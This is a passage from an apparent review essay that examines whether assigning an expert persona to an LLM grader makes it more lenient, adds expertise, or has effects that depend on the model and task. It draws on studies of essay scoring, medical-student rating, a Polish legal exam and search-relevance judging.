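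Triage is also very different from grading. Labeling a case an emergency does not give it a higher mark, and an emergency role suggests emergencies much more directly than medical expertise suggests generosity. Abdullahi and colleagues did not test a family-doctor role, which might have improved results on the routine cases.

### Telling a judge to be harsh

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a University of Idaho blog post, Overton tested severity in a setting closer to grading. He had GPT-OSS, an open-weights model from OpenAI, judge the explanations four models gave for their answers on a text-classification task. The test covered 400 cases and nine criteria, each with five levels. Overton's original prompt assigned no role but already included the instruction that evaluations "should be very critical". The scores were still close to the maximum, with all four models averaging 5.00 for relevance and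 at least 4.84 for coherence.

Overton then added three lines telling the judge to act as "an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator", to remember to respond as a harsh critic, and to check that it had been harsh but fair and change its response if necessary. Of the 36 average scores (four models on nine criteria), 33 fell and the other three stayed at 5.00.

On every criterion except coherence, this looks very much like a change in severity. Averaged over those eight criteria, the four models' scores fell by strikingly similar amounts, between 0.12 and 0.13. The models also stayed in the same order, but that alone proves little because their scores were so close to begin with.

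Coherence scores, by contrast, fell unevenly. Three models lost between 0.39 and 0.53 points, while GPT-OSS's own explanations lost 1.23, even though all four had started within 0.05 of one another. That drop moved GPT-OSS from nearly tied for first place overall to last. A uniform change in severity would not easily explain this unless a great many of GPT-OSS's explanations had only just earned top marks. The harsh prompt may instead have led the judge to penalize a flaw that had not affected its scores before.

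The scores also spread out under the harsh prompt, which Overton sees as a welcome sign of finer judgement. A change in severity alone could produce some of that spread, because scores crowded near the top of a scale have room to separate once they move down. Checking whether the new distinctions were good ones would require human scores, which the test did not include.

The three lines also do much more than assign a role. Two of them directly instruct the judge to be critical, whereas Jung and colleagues' expert prompt doesn't mention strictness or generosity. Overton's test shows that instructions about severity change how severe a judge is, but it doesn't show that a job title has the same effect.

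### The same ranking at very different levels

The leniency view requires that a model's severity can change while its ranking of the work stays about the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides strong evidence that severity and ranking can vary separately. In this preregistered audit, 12 models each scored 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times, using the same Portuguese rubric with a total score from 0 to 1,000.

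The models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 points below it, but their correlations with the human scores were all between .47 and .56. On a second set of essays, in English, the models' averages differed by 15 to 33 per cent of the score range, depending on the essay task, while two trained human raters differed by about 1 per cent.

Comparing older and newer versions of a model shows the pattern well.

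| Model | Average relative to human reference | Correlation | QWK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

Sonnet 4.6 ranked the essays slightly more like the human raters than Sonnet 4.5 did, but it scored them 133 points lower, and its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) fell by 0.11. The main change was in severity, but QWK alone could suggest that the new version was worse at judging essays. The two Llama models' scores differ by 70 points, but their QWK is the same because one model scores a little above the human reference and the other a little below.

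The audit compares models rather than roles, and switching to a new version of a model changes much more than adding one sentence to a prompt does. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, the models stayed in nearly the same order of severity for the Portuguese one (a rank correlation of .89), but the order changed considerably for the English one (.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones made some models stricter and others more lenient, by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. So changes to a prompt can affect severity even when they have nothing to do with roles.

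The models' severity in the audit also varied with the human score. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 below it. Some of that is a statistical artefact, because essays that got an unusually low human score by chance will look overrated by any other rater. On the English essays, Sunkavalli removed the artefact by using one human rater to sort the essays and the other to measure the gap. The pattern held on two of the four tasks, was absent on one and reversed on the last.

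### Models that aren't generous to begin with

In Sunkavalli's audit, 11 of the 12 models were stricter than the human reference on the Brazilian essays, and all 11 models that scored the English essays were stricter than the trained raters. These results don't support a popular version of the leniency view, which holds that language models naturally tend to flatter and that an expert role strengthens this tendency.

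The results in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* are even harder to reconcile with this view. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five open-weights models on three collections of essays, using two versions of a prompt that opens with "You are an expert essay grader". In all 30 combinations, the model's average score was below the human average, by between 0.05 and 1.57 points on a five- or six-point scale.

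The strictness was mostly in grammar and similar details. On essays by English learners, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored grammar about a full point too low on a scale from 1 to 5, but with the shorter prompt it scored cohesion only 0.12 too low. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters make allowances for a learner's age and first language, while a model without this information may hold everyone to the standard of a native speaker. They didn't test this, but it resembles the idea that a role could affect scores by changing what the model expects of the student.

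These results rule out the claim that the word "expert" always pushes scores above human ones, but the word could still raise scores. Kucia and colleagues didn't test a prompt without the role, so the same models might have been even stricter without it.

Other models pull scores towards the middle, which is neither leniency nor severity. Mathew and colleagues found that their models tended to overrate short, underdeveloped essays and underrate good essays with small language errors. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a project covering three British universities, found the same pattern in much newer models. It compared the official marks of 761 psychology essays with marks from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, every model gave essays with a human mark of 50 several points more and essays with a 75 several points less. Even the most basic prompt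 told the model to act as an "experienced" examiner. Some of the other prompts described the expected spread of marks or told the model to correct its bias, but the problem remained even with the best-performing prompts.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found an extreme case in 50 first-year bioscience essays marked by GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Their statistical model predicts that a language model would give about 66 out of 100 to an essay that a human marked at 50, and about 67 to one that a human marked at 80. If a role added three marks to every score, the weak essay's score would move further from the human mark and the strong essay's score would move closer. Whether the role seemed to help or harm agreement would therefore depend on how many weak and strong essays were in the sample.

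Kay and colleagues also show that the average mark can easily change for reasons unrelated to a role. When GPT-5.1 had only the essay and the rubric, its average was 3.6 marks below the human average. When it marked the essays one after another in a single chat, with the same marking prompt, its average was 7.3 marks above it. The researchers have no clear explanation for this difference of almost 11 marks. Since severity varies this much, a persona could plausibly shift scores by a few per cent of the scale, but without controls it is hard to attribute such a shift to the role.

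A weaker version of the leniency view could still be true. In this version, a role changes how severe a model already is, whether or not the model is generous by default. But this doesn't imply that experts are lenient in general, and a role could raise one model's scores and lower another's.

### What the view predicts

If the role changes only the model's severity, the average score should move, while the rank correlation with human scores should stay about the same. The model's rankings of the students under the expert and baseline prompts should also match about as closely as its rankings from two runs of the same prompt. In the medical-student study, GPT-4o's ratings came close to this pattern, and Mathew and colleagues found that different prompts for the same model mostly preserved the order of the essays.

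Rank agreement can change even if the role only makes the model more lenient. If the model gives whole-number scores, it may now give a 5 to two students who previously got a 4 and a 5, so a tie replaces a real difference. Small drops in rank correlation near the top of the scale are therefore weak evidence against this view. Averaging several runs or using the model's full distribution of scores would reduce the problem.

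If this view is right, the effect on absolute agreement also depends on where the model starts. In the medical-student study, the scores were already too high, so greater leniency could only reduce agreement. For a model that starts well below the human average, like Sonnet 4.6 on the Brazilian essays, the same role should bring the scores closer to the human ones and raise the intraclass correlation (ICC) and QWK, with little change in ranking. Someone who saw only the ICC might conclude that the role made the model a better rater of the essays and a worse rater of the medical students, even though both results came from the same small rise in scores.

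If the role makes the model more lenient in general, scores should rise about as much on items that need no medical knowledge, such as whether the student summarises, as on items that do. Leniency would be the wrong explanation if scores rose only on items where a doctor would have recognised good reasoning, and the rank correlation with the human raters improved on those items.

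## The view that the role adds no expertise

The instruction to act as a rater with medical expertise contains no medical knowledge and no grading standard, so any expertise in GPT-4o's scores had to be in the model already or come from elsewhere in the prompt. If the model lacked the expertise the doctors had, calling it an expert could not bring its scores closer to theirs.

This is compatible with the leniency view, because a role could make a model more generous and still teach it nothing.

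### What an expert rater has

A doctor knows that a student questioning a stroke patient should ask when the symptoms began, because some treatments work only in the first hours. A rater who didn't know this might give no credit for the question. But GPT-4o surely has this knowledge, and probably most of the medical knowledge a beginner would need for the four cases. For this task, the claim that the model lacks medical knowledge is the weakest part of the argument.

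Experience with comparable students is harder to replace. Doctors who teach have watched many beginners, so they know which questions nearly everyone asks and which ones only a strong student thinks of. The expert prompt supplies none of that experience, and a model's training data probably contain few scored conversations of this kind. *Teaching raters to see*, an article on training raters in health professions education, describes rating as a skill that people have to develop and don't automatically gain by reading a rubric. Much of what people know about such skills is also hard to put fully into words. *From Code to Courtroom* (2025), a survey of LLM judges in software engineering, makes a similar point about programmers and suggests that models could learn from interviews with experts or from recordings of experts thinking aloud while they evaluate code.

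Some groups of raters also agree on their own standard. In *Validation of a competence-based assessment of medical students’ performance*, the assessors discussed each competence during training to build a shared idea of it. Raters usually don't publish what they agree on in these discussions, so a model can't have learned it, and giving the model a role can't bring it out.

Even when experts publish their reasons, those reasons may differ from their practice. *Judge AI* (2026), which compares GPT's legal decisions with those of human judges, concludes that language models are likely to apply rules more formalistically than judges do, because the models learn from the "official story" in written opinions. GPT's decisions resembled those of law students more than those of professional judges. The paper leaves open whether better prompts could fix this, and limits its conclusion to models without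 fine-tuning or training on human feedback.

But the argument from a local standard holds only if the raters share one. According to *The do’s, don’ts and don’t knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, a set of guidelines for medical educators, supervisors who watch the same encounter rate it differently whatever form they use. Their criteria come from their own training and practice, and recent experiences often influence them. Rater training reduces these differences but doesn't remove them. The two doctors in the medical-student study agreed so poorly with each other that there may have been no shared standard for the model to miss.

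Models also tend to agree less with human raters on work that the raters themselves disagree about. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found this for both GPT-4o and Llama on a set of rated model responses, although one essay task showed the opposite. Low agreement with experts therefore doesn't always mean that a model lacks expertise.

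### Knowledge the model has but doesn't use

A role can't add facts to a model, but it might get the model to use facts it already has. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. A user asked for a framework, with Python code, to predict and prevent sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model's response was a generic prediction pipeline. When the prompt included the words "as a data scientist", the response included a warning that the large volumes of fluid doctors normally give for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury, because the brain may swell.

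The model must already have had this medical knowledge, since the added words contain none of it. Oddly, the role that led the model to use it wasn't a medical one. A single pair of answers can also differ by chance, so the example is better evidence of what a role might do than of how often it does it.

A role can also make a model fail at a problem it otherwise solves. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report that Mistral-7B, a small open-weights model, correctly calculated the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice when it had no role. Only one of the 36 outcomes, a double one, totals less than 3. When given the role of a maths expert, it counted nine such outcomes.

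Someone using a model for grading could check which kind of gap they face by asking it, without a role, why a student should ask a stroke patient when the symptoms began. If the model explains this well but gives students no credit for asking, a role might help, and so might a plain reminder. If it can't explain this, it lacks the knowledge a role would need to draw on. The model almost certainly couldn't explain the doctors' unwritten standard if asked about it in the same way.

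### Expert roles on questions with known answers

Basil and colleagues found that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. They tested six models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, using both expert and low-knowledge personas. If expert roles reliably brought out unused knowledge, the models should have answered more questions correctly with an expert persona.

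Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, measured accuracy on a wider range of questions. They gave nine open-weights models 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, totaling 21,575 questions. They wrote some expert roles by hand, such as "expert in biology", and had a language model write others to fit each question, at three levels of detail.

The expert persona improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of role. On most of those tasks, it made no significant difference. In one of the best cases, Llama 3.1 70B with moderately specific roles, accuracy improved on 37 per cent of tasks. Gemma 2 27B with the most specific roles got worse on 22 per cent of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

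Across all models and tasks, the tailored roles produced significant gains at the two more specific levels, while broad roles and handwritten ones did not. A tailored role can contain a hint about the question. "Expert in Minoan civilization" identifies the subject of a history question, which could help even if the claim of expertise does nothing. "A rater with medical expertise" is a broad role and gives no such hint about the student's conversation. Moving the role's field one step closer to the question's (from unrelated to related, or from related to the same) raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

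Irrelevant details often changed the models' accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also told the models that they had a certain name or favourite colour, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. These results come from the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task, so they exaggerate the effect of a typical name or colour. Still, if "Your favorite color is green" can change a model's answers, a change after adding an expert role is weak evidence that expertise caused it.

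Hu and colleagues found clearer harm. They tested twelve personas, eight of them experts in fields such as writing, maths and coding, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. In their main comparison, accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 per cent with the shortest version and 66.3 per cent with the longest. Their results for five small models, of 7 or 8 billion parameters, also let us compare a matching expert with personas in general.

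| Model | No persona | Average of all 12 personas | Matching expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

All five models did worse with the matching expert persona than with no persona. Compared with the average persona, the matching expert did better in two models, worse in two and the same in one, and the differences average out to almost zero. For these models, using a persona at all mattered much more than whether its expertise matched.

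With the expert persona, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3 to 21.8 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. A model that could no longer recall the relevant facts should still score about 25 per cent, so the largest losses probably have another cause. The persona may have disrupted how the model gave its answers, for example by making it favour one letter or reply in a form the scoring didn't recognise. Larger models might not have this problem.

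### Sounding more expert

Expert roles look more useful when answers are open-ended, because quality then includes style, structure and depth. Hu and colleagues had an LLM judge score such answers from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including information extraction by 0.65 and science and engineering by 0.60, but lowered the coding score by 0.65. The margins of error for single categories are often around half a point, so the individual figures are imprecise. Hu and colleagues interpret the science gain as the result of the role steering the model towards a structured format that the LLM judge preferred, without adding facts.

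Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, separated these qualities. They had GPT-4o mini, the smaller model from the medical-student study, answer 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. It answered each question without a role, with a generic expert role, and with detailed roles chosen to suit the question by two methods. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

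| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six qualities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| Generic expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role, better selection method | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

An LLM judge rated the answers deeper but less clear when the model was given a role, and accuracy hardly changed. The answers with detailed roles were also longer, with more caveats and specialist terms, which the judge might mistake for expertise. All these scores, including accuracy, come from one model judging another model's answers, so they are weaker evidence than the multiple-choice results.

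Ji and colleagues found better evidence that the added depth can be real. They took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and had eight models respond with and without the role. Expert depth, which they defined to include setting sensible priorities and noticing trade-offs and unusual cases, increased in seven of the eight models. The overall gain remained after a correction for length, and human annotators agreed well with the LLM judge on expert depth. The gain also appeared in a smaller check with LLM judges from other companies, but the effect on factual correctness was positive with some judges and negative with others.

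The gain in depth also varied greatly between models. It was nearly 20 percentage points of the scale for the Qwen models, 7.7 for GPT-5.4, and −0.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A newer model may already use the relevant knowledge without being assigned a role, though this comparison can't show that.

A role can change which knowledge a model includes and how professionally it presents that knowledge. An LLM rater with an expert role could explain its scores more convincingly without making them more accurate, and a teacher who reads the explanation to check a score might trust the score too much.

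### From answering to grading

None of these experiments tested the personas on grading. Someone may be able to solve a problem but be a poor judge of other people's solutions, or the reverse. *From Code to Courtroom* notes that a model that can write correct code can't necessarily evaluate another program for the same task.

Still, the ability to do a task and the ability to judge it are related. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, argues that a model's performance on a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judge first answered the question itself and then used its answer as a reference, so its judging depended mainly on its own knowledge. When it had the right answer, it became much better at spotting wrong ones, but when it was confident in a wrong answer, it penalised correct ones.

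The inference is therefore strongest for work with a right answer, such as a calculation or a factual exam question. If an expert role doesn't help a model find the answer, it probably won't help much in checking someone else's. The inference is weaker for the medical conversations, because a rater needs more than facts about strokes and also has to judge how well a beginner gathered information and ordered the questions. A role could improve that judgement without improving accuracy on any multiple-choice test of factual knowledge.

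Another result from Ji and colleagues may matter more for grading. They added constraints that a program could check, such as a word count, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase, to prompts with and without a role. In every model, adding a role lowered the share of responses that met all the constraints, by 17 to 30 percentage points overall and by 20 points in GPT-5.4. Grading also requires a model to follow written instructions closely. If the same effect occurs there, an expert role could make a model apply the stated criteria less strictly, although a word limit is very different from a criterion such as "asks questions in a logical order".

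### GPT-4o as a senior Polish judge

In one legal exam, an LLM rater with an expert role missed what the experts considered decisive. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three language models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment in a fictional case. The official examining committee marked the judgments out of 100. A pass required 50 points, and any fundamental error meant disqualification.

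GPT-4o then marked the same judgments. The prompt described it as "an expert legal analyst and senior adjudicator" specialising in Polish law, with instructions to grade with a senior judge's critical eye. GPT-4o also received the marking criteria and a list of the correct legal conclusions.

| Author of the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee, use of law (out of 30) | GPT-4o, use of law (out of 30) |
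| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o's scores would have passed them comfortably. The committee found that Claude had cited provisions that don't exist, but GPT-4o described Claude's provisions as "correctly referenced". The committee gave Bielik's judgment 1 point out of 20 for construction, noting among other things that it was dated before the appeal. GPT-4o gave it 15 and criticized the section headings.

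Greater leniency alone doesn't explain these scores well. In the Rasch model, a more lenient rater adds the same amount to the log-odds for every piece of work. If we treat the totals as shares of 100, the change that raises GPT-4.1's judgment from the committee's 37 to GPT-4o's 88 would raise Bielik's from 8 to only about 52, but GPT-4o gave Bielik's 85. GPT-4o scored the two judgments only 3 points apart, although the committee had scored them 29 points apart.

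The comments also suggest that GPT-4o sometimes misjudged an answer even when it had the relevant information. The case depended partly on whether the buyer should have asked a bidder to supply missing pages, under one paragraph of Article 107 of the procurement law. Bielik relied on a different paragraph of that article. GPT-4o had the correct paragraph in its prompt and identified the mismatch, but it didn't treat the mistake as an expert would. It called the mismatch a "minor discrepancy" and took off 2 points out of 30, whereas the committee found that Bielik had misidentified the core legal issue. GPT-4o's marking criteria listed the maximum points for each part but not how many points to deduct for a given mistake.

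This fits the idea that experts have a standard that assigning a role can't give a model. But the study is a single case with three texts and one model, GPT-4o, which was already an older model by then. All three texts came from language models, so the study doesn't show how GPT-4o would have marked human candidates. The committee knew it was marking AI-written work, which could have made it harsher, though its members denied this.

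Karp and colleagues never had GPT-4o mark the judgments without the expert role, so the study doesn't show whether the role raised the scores, lowered them or had no effect. It does show that an expert role, even with marking criteria and correct answers, doesn't guarantee expert grading.

### When a role does help

One objection to this view is that roles sometimes improve results, so they must sometimes add something. In the triage study by Abdullahi and colleagues, medical roles made the models more accurate on emergency cases. The roles also improved calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right, by about 20 percentage points. In Xiao and colleagues' study, the better-selected detailed roles beat the prompt without a role on medical questions, averaging 4.46 against 4.39, and did slightly better on requests for advice generally. The prompt without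 a role did better on questions that asked for an explanation of a concept.

These gains don't require new expertise. In the triage study, both calibration and accuracy got worse on routine cases, so the likelier explanation is still a lower threshold for calling a case an emergency. In Xiao and colleagues' study, the medical gain came with more caution and structure, which suit someone asking about chest pain. The roles seem to have changed the models' behaviour in ways that happened to fit the task.

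Expertise is partly a matter of behaving appropriately for the task, such as asking about the dangerous possibilities first or knowing which mistake matters. If a role reliably produced that behaviour in grading, it would be useful whether or not anyone called it expertise. The claim that a role can never make a model grade more like an expert is therefore unproven. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a broad expert role doesn't reliably make a model more accurate and can't give it knowledge of what a particular group of experts has agreed on.

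### Why missing expertise doesn't explain the rise

Any expertise that GPT-4o lacked as a rater of medical students was missing under both prompts, so that lack can't by itself explain why the scores rose when Jung and colleagues added the expert text. It can explain why the role failed to improve agreement with human raters.

A lack of expertise also doesn't obviously raise or lower scores overall. A rater who doesn't understand medicine will overlook some faults, which raises scores, and some signs of good reasoning, which lowers them. In the Polish exam, overlooked faults clearly had the larger effect. Overlooked reasoning could have the larger effect in a conversation where a student asks a subtle but important question, or on item 4, where a literal reading of the criterion may hide good medical reasoning.

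The low agreement figures in the medical-student study are also weaker evidence of missing expertise than they appear. GPT-4o agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them far less, with or without the role. This could be because it is a weaker model that a role can't improve, but its scores were also much too high. With the baseline prompt at the higher temperature, its average was 0.6 points above the human average. If its scores were about as spread out as GPT-4o's, even a perfect correlation with the human scores would have given an intraclass correlation of only about 0.29. Its poor agreement is therefore little evidence of how well it understood the students' reasoning.

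If the role adds no expertise, it must raise scores in some other way. It might make the model more lenient, or make it follow the written criteria less closely and reward a good overall impression instead. The second possibility would fit Ji and colleagues' finding on constraints, but they didn't test it on grading, and following the criteria less closely could lower scores as easily as raise them.

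## The view that the effect depends on the model and the task

Perhaps giving a grader an expert role has no typical effect to explain. Jung and colleagues tested two models from one company with one pair of prompts, and the same added words might have a different effect, or none, when another model grades other work.

This view is useful only when someone can name what the effect depends on, because "it depends" on its own fits every possible result. The main candidates are the form of the answer, the strength of the model, and how far the model's scores were from the human ones before anyone added a role.

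### The form of the answer

In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, rate 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They then added a role to the start of the prompt, telling the model to assume that it was "a professional and careful human evaluator" doing paid work. In one version the model gave only a number, and in another it analysed the summary before rating it. The table gives the Pearson correlation with human ratings.

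| Quality | Number only, no role | Number only, with role | Analysis first, no role | Analysis first, with role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Consistency | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Fluency | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

When the model gave only a number, the role lowered the correlations by 0.09 on average, which Chiang and Lee describe as a significant drop. When the model wrote its analysis first, the average drop was 0.03, and they found no significant decrease. They also report no significant decrease for a third version, in which the model explained its rating afterwards. But the published figures for that version with the role are identical, on all four qualities, to the figures without the role at a lower temperature. This looks like a copying error, so the analysis-first results are safer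 evidence.

Greater leniency alone can't easily explain the drop in correlation when the model gave only a number, because a constant difference between raters doesn't affect a Pearson correlation. The role must have changed how the model scored the summaries relative to one another. But the role's content may have mattered little. A generic description of a polite, honest and helpful AI assistant lowered the correlations by 0.11 on average, slightly more than the evaluator role did. Reducing the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, with no role, lowered them by 0.09.

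The temperature effect probably arises because each rating was an average of several sampled scores. At a low temperature the samples are nearly identical, so the average loses the fractions that separate one summary from another. A role could have the same effect by concentrating the model's probability on a single score, though nobody has tested this. The three comparisons also went from 20 samples per rating to five, which may explain part of the drop, although Chiang and Lee found that using more than five samples made little difference.

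The form of the answer affected agreement with human raters more than the role did. Without a role, asking the model to analyze the text before scoring it, instead of asking for only a number, raised the correlation for coherence from 0.34 to 0.64. This gain was about twice the largest drop caused by adding the role. Letting the model answer freely raised the correlation for three of the four qualities, even though the model still mostly replied with a single number.

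Both prompts in the medical-student study ask for a two-sentence explanation, so they are closer to the versions in which the role hardly mattered. On this evidence, the expert role should have barely changed GPT-4o's ranking of the students, which fits the close agreement between its ratings under the two prompts. But the evidence comes from GPT-3.5, an old model, and we can't tell from a correlation whether its scores went up.

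### Choosing between two answers

Leniency has no effect on some judging tasks. If a judge only has to pick the better of two answers, a general tendency to give high marks favours neither. Giving the judge a role can then improve its agreement with experts only by changing the criteria it applies.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, ran such a test with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5, to 25 requests about diet and 25 about mental health. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared the same pairs in their own fields, as did ten lay people per field.

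| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and experts, no persona | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 and experts, expert persona | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people, no persona | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and lay people, expert persona | 76% | 76% |

The abstract gives only the two figures for GPT-4's agreement with experts when it used the persona, 68 and 64 per cent, so a reader could easily mistake them for its ordinary agreement with experts.

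Szymanski and colleagues conclude that expert tasks benefit from an expert persona. Their results give this some support, since GPT-4 moved towards the experts and away from the lay people in both fields. But four percentage points is only one comparison out of 25. The round figures make it likely that the researchers scored GPT-4 against each group's majority choice. If they did, a single changed verdict in each field could produce all four differences.

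They also asked about particular qualities, with roughly ten comparisons per quality in each field. With the persona, agreement on accuracy in dietetics rose from 56 to 67 per cent, and agreement on clarity in mental health fell from 70 to 40 per cent. The samples are far too small to establish either change, but the fall in clarity is plausible because the psychologists wanted short, simple answers and GPT-4 tended to treat detail as clarity. An expert role might strengthen that tendency, much as it made answers deeper but less clear in the study by Xiao and colleagues.

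### Whether stronger models react less

The best evidence that roles don't affect strong models comes from a study of small models. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested open-weights models with up to 14 billion parameters as judges. Each judge was given a question in maths, science or general reasoning, the correct answer and another model's answer, and decided whether that answer was right. Five of the judges did this with each of six personas and with no persona, making 64,824 judgements each time. They gave either a quick one-word verdict or a verdict after reasoning at length. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the personas.

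| Judge | Verdict | No persona | Supportive teacher (lenient) | Critical reviewer (strict) | Industry professional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Quick | 86.79 | 76.59 | 86.67 | 86.29 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Reasoned | 83.70 | 81.26 | 78.34 | 84.49 |
| Phi-4-mini | Quick | 88.22 | 86.93 | 86.86 | 86.82 |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoned | 87.61 | 86.51 | 75.70 | 85.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | Quick | 87.56 | 89.71 | 89.02 | 88.35 |
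| Qwen3-4B | Reasoned | 87.81 | 87.79 | 87.71 | 88.01 |
| Phi-4 | Quick | 89.55 | 89.33 | 89.80 | 89.60 |
| Phi-4 | Reasoned | 87.17 | 85.90 | 87.26 | 87.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | Quick | 89.51 | 89.40 | 89.38 | 89.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoned | 87.93 | 88.01 | 87.75 | 88.12 |

The lenient persona lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 10 points when the model gave quick verdicts, and the strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's by about 12 when the model reasoned at length. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B's quick verdicts varied by only 0.08 points across the six personas and stayed within 0.19 points of the result without a persona.

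However, this test uses right-or-wrong verdicts, which are very different from grades. The judge is given the correct answer and told to look only at the final answer. A capable model only has to check whether the two answers match, so a persona has little to influence. A student's clinical reasoning has no answer key, and reasonable raters can disagree about whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. Qwen3-14B might be much less steady when grading it. Laddha and colleagues found that the two abilities differ. Phi-4 was the most accurate on right-or-wrong verdicts but came ninth of 16 when the judges scored the overall quality of conversations.

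The personas also include scoring advice. The supportive teacher is told to give partial credit and reward effort, although the task doesn't allow partial credit. Laddha and colleagues suspect that a weak judge given these instructions starts deciding whether the attempt was reasonable rather than whether it was right. If so, LLaMA-3.1-8B was partly following bad instructions. The industry professional, even with its scoring advice, is the closest of the six to a plain expert. It changed quick verdicts by at most 1.4 points and reasoned ones by at most 2.5.

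All six personas, including the lenient one and the strict one, improved Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Since opposite instructions both helped, the cause may be the extra text rather than its content. A neutral passage of the same length would have tested this, as it would in the medical-student study.

### When the stronger model reacts more

A test on search results contradicts the idea that strong models resist roles. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) had six models judge how relevant documents were to search queries. They added "You are acting as", followed by a description, before an established judging prompt that they left unchanged, so the test isolates the effect of a role much better than most.

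The study used personas that matched the subject of the query and personas that were deliberately mismatched. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, one matching persona was a sociology professor and one mismatched persona was a nightclub interior designer. The 54 queries in one collection were mostly short and factual, while the 86 in the other were longer and more open-ended. The table shows how each kind of persona changed agreement with human judgements, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and averaged over the study's two sources of descriptions.

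| Model | Matching expert, factual queries | Matching expert, open-ended queries | Mismatched persona, factual queries | Mismatched persona, open-ended queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
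| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.13 |

Within the LLaMA and Qwen families, the large model was steadier than the small one, as expected, but the OpenAI models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o agreed less with the human judgements under all eight personas in the study, on both collections, while GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. The same two models scored the medical students, so GPT-4o's sensitivity can't be explained by its being an unusually weak model.

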